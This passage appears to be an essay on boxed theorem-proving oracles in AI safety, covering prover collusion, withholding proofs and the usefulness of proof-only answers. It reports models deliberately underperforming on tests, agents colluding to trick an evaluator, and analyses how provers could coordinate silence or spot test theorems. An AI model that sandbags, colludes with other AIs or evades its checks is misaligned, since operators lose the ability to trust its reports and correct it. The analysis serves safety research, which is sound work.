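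A real program must eventually stop searching for proofs. Two FairBots that look only at proofs up to a fixed length still cooperate if the limit is high enough, but nobody knows how high it must be in practice. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem. He also warns that AIs able to read each other's code could collude against the people they work for in ways that people can neither match nor detect.

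### What this implies for boxed provers

The theorem supports Bob's claim that AIs can coordinate, in the sense that programs can be written to do so. It does not show that an AI produced by training would behave like FairBot. The two FairBots can also read each other's code, which provers in separate boxes cannot do.

If the programs can see nothing of each other, the benefit disappears. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove this for any case in which each player could change what its program does without changing what the other player sees. A player in the prisoner's dilemma could then replace a cooperative program with one that looks the same but defects, and the opponent could not respond because it would not notice. The only stable outcomes, at least among those where nobody chooses at random, are those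 of the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect. In simulations with a small library of programs, cooperation generally increased as the programs had more information about each other.

This is a reason to keep provers ignorant of each other, but it protects the operators only if withholding is a prisoner's dilemma, which depends on the plan. Suppose that each proof withheld by one of twenty genies adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a takeover worth 1,000 to every genie. Withholding then gains a genie 0.5 but loses it the reward of 1, so whatever the others do, it does better by answering. If all twenty withheld, though, each would get 10, compared with 1 if they all answered. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the genies can't see each other's code, they should all answer.

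The earlier plan, by contrast, fails if any of the twenty genies answers, so a genie that expects the others to withhold does best by withholding too. Mutual withholding is already stable in the ordinary game, and it remains stable when the code is hidden. The genies would still have to expect each other to withhold, but a Schelling point may be enough to create that expectation.

Provers may also know more about each other than the operators intend. If the operators run many copies of one AI, each copy that can examine its own code also knows the others' code. It may also conclude that the others will decide as it does, as Yudkowsky and Nesov argued. The theorem of Duclaux and colleagues does not address this, because it assumes that a player can change its own choice while the other player's stays the same.

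Different goals protect against coordination less than they seem to. The FairBot proof doesn't depend on the programs' goals. Different goals do make it harder to find a plan that benefits everyone, but nshepperd's compromise suggests that one may exist if enough is at stake.

### Underperformance in existing models

Experiments in 2025 showed that language models sometimes do badly on tests on purpose. When the material in a test suggested that a high score would lead developers to remove an ability from the model or not deploy it, some models gave wrong answers to questions they could otherwise get right. Some wrote in their reasoning that they meant to score lower. This usually happened in a minority of trials, and the researchers had designed the situations to provoke it.

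In other experiments, one team trained models to hide an ability and a second team tried to identify them. The second team often could not tell a model that was holding back from one that was weaker. Further training on correct answers brought out the hidden ability more effectively than questioning did. The operators of a checked box could train a prover on theorems with known proofs, but they have no proof of the theorem they are asking about. They could reward any valid proof of that theorem, but they would have nothing to reward if the prover never submitted one.

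There is also some evidence of AIs sacrificing their own results for other AIs. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents reportedly worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for the rest. The agents could pass information to each other, so the incidents are weak evidence about provers in sealed boxes. But they count against the assumption that each AI will put its own outcome first.

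### Making withholding less attractive

Fischer thought strategic silence might be fatal to his own proposal, the box with an interactive verifier, because an AI could use silence to guide the operators towards an unsafe plan. He suggested two partial remedies.

One proposal was to commit in advance to a rule for which question follows each answer. This lowers p, the chance that a missing answer brings the prover some benefit, provided the rule has few enough branches for the operators to check them all. The operators also have to keep to the rule whatever they come to suspect about the provers, because otherwise a prover could influence them through their suspicions. Fischer feared that people might be unable to write a rule in advance that was still good enough for a pivotal act. Even with a fixed rule, the prover can choose silence, and the rule can limit the harm from that silence but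 cannot make the box useful.

The other remedy was to run different AIs, and to modify or stop using any that seemed to be holding back. Suppose the operators give one theorem to ten provers, each able to prove it, and each withholds its proof with probability one half. The chance that all ten stay silent is 1 in 1,024 if they decide independently, but still one half if they all reason the same way. Variety also makes it pointless for one prover to withhold alone, since it gives up its reward and another prover submits the proof anyway.

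*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) makes the bolder claim that isolated, very different superintelligences cannot coordinate on sustained deception. It compares them to students who say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks each which tyre it was. Two lying students who guess at random will agree only a quarter of the time.

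This works well against invented details, but the students could all say that they don't remember. That answer has no details to get wrong, and they would not need to arrange it beforehand. Similarly, a prover that wants to withhold a proof only has to submit nothing, which may be the easiest Schelling point. Varied provers therefore protect the operators better against AIs that have to agree on a false story than against AIs that only have to stay silent.

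Operators can also test provers on problems of known difficulty. Suppose they mix ten theorems whose proofs they have kept secret with ten open ones. Suppose also that the prover can prove all twenty and wants to withhold three proofs, but cannot tell which theorems are tests. The chance that all three are for open theorems is about 10.5%, so nearly nine times in ten the operators will see the prover fail on a theorem they know has a proof. One failure may only mean that the proof was hard to find, but repeated failures on easy theorems would be suspicious.

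The test is useless if the prover can recognise the theorems whose proofs the operators already have. Duclaux and colleagues argue more generally that testing can deter bad behaviour only if the AI cannot distinguish tests from real use. Fischer did not consider the method completely safe, because nobody can reliably predict how difficult an open question is.

The remaining remedy is to limit the prover's goals in time, so that late benefits are worth little or nothing to it. Christiano suggested an AI that wants its reward button pressed as soon as possible, or one that cares only about some bounded period. Suppose a benefit loses half its value every hour, answering now is worth 1, and an immediate takeover would be worth a million. A takeover that needs a full day is then worth only about 0.06, so the AI answers even if the takeover is certain to succeed. But one that needs ten hours is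 still worth almost 1,000. A strict deadline is safer because anything after it is worth nothing to the AI.

The operators would have to build an AI that really has such a goal and keeps it. The LessWrong user DanArmak objected that this might be the hardest part of making an AI friendly, if the AI becomes powerful by rewriting itself. Even "press the button" has loopholes, since an AI might find some unexpected event that counts as a press. Christiano answered that a simple goal should be easier to preserve than one nobody can write down, and that he was not claiming to have solved the problem. Yudkowsky thought this had taken them away from boxing, and wrote that what people could do once they knew how to give an AI a stable goal was "a whole different topic".

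## Whether the answers are worth having

Suppose the checker has no bugs, the box leaks nothing, and the prover submits a proof whenever it can find one. The operators can then safely learn that a theorem of their choice has a proof. In the Arbital dialogue, Bob calls even this system useless because he cannot see what anyone would do with the answers.

### Bob's objection

Alice replies that the box could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob agrees that some fields would be decades ahead if they had always had such a box. He thinks his own field, the mathematics of AI alignment as MIRI practises it, would be only a week or a month ahead, because its researchers spend most of their time working out what a theorem should say. They rarely have an exact statement without knowing whether it is true, and when this happens, it lasts perhaps seven days before they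 move on.

The result on cooperating programs fits this description. Once someone has defined FairBot, the proof that two FairBots cooperate takes four short steps and Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955. A mathematician with a checked box could have confirmed the result at any time since then, but only after thinking of FairBot. Barasz and colleagues published their paper in 2014. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem about accurate and trusted systems also has a short proof once the definitions are in place.

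Bob's estimate may still be too low. To work on Levine's open problem, the operators could ask whether two particular FairBots cooperate when they search proofs of up to a million symbols, then half a million, and so on. People have been able to ask this for years rather than seven days, but it is hard to see how the answer would avert a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and alexei raise the same difficulty in *Relevant limited AI*, with a slightly different machine. It proves theorems in higher-order logic (HOL), which allows statements about all properties of numbers as well as all numbers, and it does not know the exact code of the program that checks its proofs. They grant that such an oracle might be safe in the strong sense that it has no kind of option its owners have failed to consider. But they add that "nobody has yet stated a plan which could save the world" with only a superhuman ability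 to detect provable theorems.

They treat the existence of such a plan as an open problem. A solution would be a task that a limited AI could carry out and that would go a long way towards preventing catastrophe. The task might have a goal that is exceptionally easy to specify, or it might suit an AI that runs a known algorithm and does not improve itself. It might also leave the AI so few options that people can foresee them all, with one of them being a solution that people could not have identified themselves. The provability oracle has few enough options, but nobody has shown that they include a solution.

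Yudkowsky and alexei argue that declaring that humanity should build only provability oracles would not help. They say humanity cannot coordinate well enough to build just one kind of AI indefinitely, and the oracle has no obvious use that would stop people from building other kinds.

### Letting the AI choose the theorem

Alice had suggested asking the AI for the form of a *tiling agent*, an AI that builds successors which keep its goals. Bob would not let the AI propose theorems either, because he feared that a design it described might hide a trap. His field has already found several possible traps, including blackmail and Pascal's mugging, in which someone controls a decision by promising an enormous payoff with a tiny probability.

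A theorem that fills a page can carry as much information as a page of prose. Checking the proof removes false theorems but leaves the AI a vast number of true ones to choose from. The operators could limit its choice to about ten bits by having it pick from a list of 1,000 theorems, but then people would again have to think of the theorems.

That restriction can discard valuable results. Anthropic describes how someone asked its AI model Claude about the Riemann hypothesis. Claude could not resolve it but proved another result along the way, offered to write a paper about it, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied how the result related to earlier work, and a Lean version passed the standard checking tool. A checked box given the same request would have output 0, and the operators would have destroyed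 the new theorem with everything else.

### Pivotal acts and the safe-but-useless trade-off

Alice claims that the box would advance mathematics, but Bob objects that she is back to adding one more thing to a big pool. His complaint is based on Arbital's definition of pivotal acts, which the LessWrong post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Arbital calls the term *guarded*, meaning that people will be tempted to stretch it and should not. Someone whose project turns out to matter less than they hoped can usually find a chain of reasoning that links it to the survival of humanity.

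The provability oracle, one of Arbital's examples, would advance mathematics. Mathematics can help alignment research, which might help humanity survive. Each step is plausible, but many other things also advance mathematics, so one more is unlikely to change the outcome much.

A pivotal act would provide something that would otherwise be missing. Suppose an AI could copy fifty researchers' minds into computers and run them 10,000 times faster. Each would have nearly fourteen months to think in a single hour. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would be working much faster than the people building dangerous AI.

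In 2022 Yudkowsky described a trade-off between safety and usefulness in AI systems. A sponge is very safe, he wrote, but building one does not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to. His example of a pivotal act, one that would stop the others, was destroying every GPU, the type of chip used for most AI. He did not recommend this, but offered it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He concluded that no pivotal act was weak enough for its weakness to make it safe.

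That conclusion seems too quick for a theorem prover, which may be very capable at mathematics even if people see only one digit of its output. Yudkowsky had discussed such a case with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a LessWrong post from April 2022, quotes Yudkowsky imagining aliens who will hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers. People might then build a fairly shallow system that learned many patterns of proof by practising on its own. He thought this could be much easier than building a general AI safely, and said that if a proof were all it took, "I would pivot there!"

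Yudkowsky would welcome the machine if there were a use for it. But the aliens' offer is hypothetical, and nobody has found a theorem that would make the machine useful.

### Proposed uses, and who writes the statement

Fischer listed possible uses for his box with an interactive verifier, and judged each by whether it was feasible and would be pivotal. The operators could extract a whole design through a series of yes-or-no questions, but someone must first specify exactly what the design has to do.

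| Use | Fischer's judgement | What the operators have to define |
|---|---|---|
| Software and hardware built to specification | Clearly possible, probably not pivotal | Correct behaviour for every input |
| Finding software flaws and breaking ciphers | Clearly possible, probably not pivotal | A successful attack |
| Better components for AI systems | Probably possible, not pivotal | Better performance |
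| Molecular machines | Perhaps possible, clearly pivotal | The machine's task and surroundings, in the terms of physics |
| AI models that people can understand | Perhaps possible, maybe pivotal | Understandable |

The uses that would matter most are the ones nobody knows how to specify.

A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers is easy to specify. An engineer can write, "There is a circuit with at most N gates that gives the correct sum for every pair of inputs", and lower N each time the box returns 1. The statement covers all 2<sup>128</sup> pairs of inputs, and the engineer can add limits on delay and power use. This is a good use for a checked box, and a chip company might pay well for the results.

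For a molecular machine, the operators could in principle state that a certain arrangement of atoms, placed in a certain liquid, will build a certain part within one second. They would also have to describe the liquid, any relevant impurities, and what the machine must not do. Ruling out harm to people would require a mathematical description of people and of harm. Fischer said he was not qualified to judge how hard such a specification would be to write, or how much of the design work it would leave to the AI.

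Developers train neural networks by adjusting millions or billions of numbers to reduce errors on a task. To get a model that people can understand, Fischer proposed that the operators ask for an ordinary program that makes equally few errors. They could require, for instance, a program of at most 10,000 lines, in modules of at most 100 lines, that misclassifies at most 2% of a set of medical images. A checker can count the lines and the errors, but it cannot test whether a doctor can understand the program. Even short modules can be impossible to follow. Fischer accepted that his idea depends on someone defining a space of interpretable programs. He also warned that a program people select for its low error rate may be unsafe for other reasons, even though the AI could not have picked it out of malice.

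David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a broader version in 2024 under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. Developers would supply a mathematical model of the world and a statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier would check a proof that the AI system stays safe in that model. Theorem provers have improved since then, which makes the proofs look much more attainable but helps less with the world model and the definition of safety. A proof covers only what happens in the model. If an untrusted AI writes the model, that AI has the rich channel that Bob refused to give it.

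Sarma and Hay proposed a more modest use. They treated computer algebra systems, the programs that simplify equations and solve integrals, as primitive mathematical oracles, and argued that connecting them to theorem provers would give safety researchers well-defined problems. People can already write the statements for such a system to prove, because they are about mathematics from the start, but the answers would have the same value as ordinary research.

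### Making money with theorems

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes using an AI that produces machine-readable proofs to earn $100 billion or more, perhaps in finance, materials science or nuclear energy. The money would fund an international organisation that watches for dangerous AI research and persuades people to stop it. The AI could help with the surveillance by attacking common forms of cryptography and finding unknown software flaws. The post puts the annual budgets of the NSA and the CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would fund both for four years.

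Only some steps of this plan involve theorems. Even in finance, where a proof can establish that a trading strategy makes money whenever prices satisfy certain conditions, traders still have to judge whether real prices will satisfy them. Proving a theorem will not get a government to sign a treaty. The author admitted having thought much less about how to stop the research than about the earlier steps.

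One reader said the post combined a plan to make a lot of money with a plan to save the world with it. Many clever people were already looking for ways to make that much money, so the reader thought a rich patron was a more likely source. The author agreed and noted that a patron could act at once. Another reader expected people to try to steal a machine that earned so much. The author thought a machine kept offline behind good security would be safe from anyone except a state.

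### Whether the pivotal-act standard is too strict

Much of the case against the oracle depends on requiring a single act that changes everything. By the original definition of a pivotal act, an event that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. With eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, so it would be odd to reject such an improvement as too small.

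A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* argued against using the term at all, on the grounds that people do not usually make complex systems safe through heroic interventions. Engineers make nuclear plants safe mainly by adding layers of defence, so that one failure does not cause the next, even though commandos could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and safely shutting down the plant. The commenter also expected developers to come to want some alignment tools because those tools help them build better products.

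*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* makes the related proposal that humanity could change course through many acts by many people and institutions. This takes more coordination than a single decisive act but may require less extreme risks.

A defender of the term replied that the rule about complex systems is too general to help if humanity's situation is an exception. The defender argued that AI would destroy the world by default, and that no gradual process leads from there to a good future unless people take deliberate and important steps. Another participant was less sure that everything had to depend on one act, but thought that many vague plans would fail even if people carried them all out together.

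Some made-up numbers illustrate the disagreement. If the risk of catastrophe is 50% and ten safety measures each remove a fifth of the remaining risk, together they reduce it to about 5.4%. Without one of them, it would be 6.7%, so a measure that is far from pivotal is still worth 1.3 percentage points. But if a single developer adopts none of the measures and its AI carries the full 50% risk, the total risk stays at 50% or more, however careful everyone else is. So the box's usefulness depends heavily on whether other developers would use its answers.

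People might use verified software. A checked box could confirm that a program meant to isolate other programs does so, or that a new proof checker accepts no false proofs. People can write these statements because they are about how software behaves, and Breitner's con-leche already has a proof of the second kind. Anyone can adopt such software without trusting the AI that helped to verify it. The gains would be limited, since attackers can target parts that no theorem covers.

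The pivotal-act standard seems fair for a plan meant to prevent catastrophe by itself, but it is a poor way to decide whether a tool is worth building, because hardly any tool would pass. Alice's mistake was to answer a question about the whole plan by describing a useful tool.

### The Riemann hypothesis after the proof

The proof of Alice's own example, which Alpöge released on 20 November 2026, also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The forecasting site Metaculus still forecast a proof in 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann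 Hypothesis*.

Alice would therefore have got her 1. A bare yes has some value, because mathematicians could now drop the condition from the many theorems they had proved on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis, or its generalised version, is true. One of these theorems concerns Miller's test for prime numbers. If a number n is not prime, some smaller number, called a witness, can be used to show this, and the generalised hypothesis implies that at least one witness is no larger than 2(ln n)<sup>2</sup>. For a number of 300 digits, a program can try all of the roughly 950,000 candidates and be certain of the answer. This changes little in practice, because programmers already tried a few dozen random candidates, with a negligible chance of error, and mathematicians found an efficient test in 2002 that needs no unproved hypothesis.

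In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) gives another reason why the yes answer added less than one might expect. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. AI had already proved that they lie at most 3/8 away from it, and Aaronson thinks most of the hypothesis's implications for number theory already followed from that result.

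The text of the proof has been more useful than the answer "yes". Aaronson expected mathematicians to be satisfied only once they could reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thought would take years. That work has started. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six proof checkers accepted it. He has also written a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The guide is still incomplete, and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove outright.

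None of this could have happened if the operators had destroyed the file unread. They could have tried to recover the proof with Christiano's faster method, which takes about 80 questions for a proof of that size. But each question goes to a fresh prover, which has to find the proof again. If every prover needed the 41 days in Alpöge's timeline (6 October to 16 November), 80 questions in a row would take about nine years.

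A prover sealed in a checked box might not have found the proof, because it receives no hints or outside news unless the operators include them with the theorem. Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two quite different lines of thought and guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude far outpaced him. The timeline also starts with a result from OpenAI, a different company from the one that developed Claude.

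The episode also supports part of Alice's case, since machine checking worked well. Aaronson wrote that no AI result with a Lean proof had needed a retraction so far, while several without one had. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. Torres recounts that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

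A 1 confirms only the formal statement, though, not any explanation that comes with it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that, for OpenAI's announced result on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If an AI sends out a checked theorem with an account of why it is true, the check gives readers no further reason to trust the account.

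In October OpenAI released 377 results, most from a single prompt each, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres cites. When proofs are this easy to get, the hard part is knowing what to ask for, as Bob had said of his own field.

Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a warning. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that people had named this theorem, more than any other, as the early sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky expected the methods behind the proof to work for anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI. He compared the news to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but comes from a process that may go further. A box does not protect against this danger, because whoever develops the methods for a strong prover can also use them to train systems that nobody puts in a box.

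### Dangerous true answers

Operators who fix the theorem in advance stop the prover from choosing what they learn. They can still ask about something that is dangerous to know. For a cipher C, they might submit this statement:

*There is a program of at most a million bits that recovers any secret key of C from the matching public key in at most 2<sup>50</sup> steps.*

At a billion steps a second, such a program would need about thirteen days per key. If the box outputs 1, the operators know that C is insecure, although nobody outside the box has the program. They can warn the people who use C, but attackers who hear the warning will also learn that there is a program to find. If the operators then extract the program bit by bit, they will have a working attack that someone could steal. If the box outputs 0, the operators still can't promise anyone that C is secure.

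Operators may also find it hard to tell from a statement that its answer is dangerous. They could easily have put the Exponential Time Hypothesis on a list of harmless theorems, yet OpenAI's refutation of it led to the new attacks on structured lattices. An oracle that output only a 1 would have revealed that the conjecture was false but not the method, which the attacks also need. The next surprise of this kind might do more harm.

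Even a bare yes can affect what people do. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the price of a bet that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He considered that an overreaction, but one theorem had still greatly changed what people expected from other problems, and such expectations attract money and effort. Fischer worried in 2022 that public knowledge of a machine like his would probably increase investment in making AI more capable.

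Keeping an answer secret depends on the people who know it as well as on the box. Alpöge had his proof by 16 November and released it on the 20th. He wrote that he had discussed a constraint on the timing with Anthropic's leadership, and that he alone was responsible for feeling unable to wait any longer. The theorem was harmless, but people who learned that a major cipher was broken would also have to decide whom to tell and when, and some would be impatient.

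### Developers who do not use boxes

The debate about boxes assumed that developers would want one. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers its title with "They won't." Fifteen years earlier, sceptics had told Yudkowsky and others that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. The reply was that burying the computers under a dozen metres of concrete would make the AI safe but useless. Since then, companies have connected their models to the internet and let them run code, because an AI that can read email and use the web earns more money.

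The supplement also argues that a box would fail if anyone used it for something valuable. An AI allowed to speak to only one person could still act on the world through her if she built the inventions it described without fully understanding them. This argument is strong when the AI hands over designs but much weaker when it sends a single digit about a theorem somebody else wrote, a case the supplement does not discuss.

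Developers have little commercial reason to build a checked box, because it gives up nearly everything customers pay for. Mathematicians have nevertheless adopted one part of it, the proof checker. Alpöge and Claude exchanged ideas freely for weeks without a box, and other people then relied on proof checkers to confirm the result.
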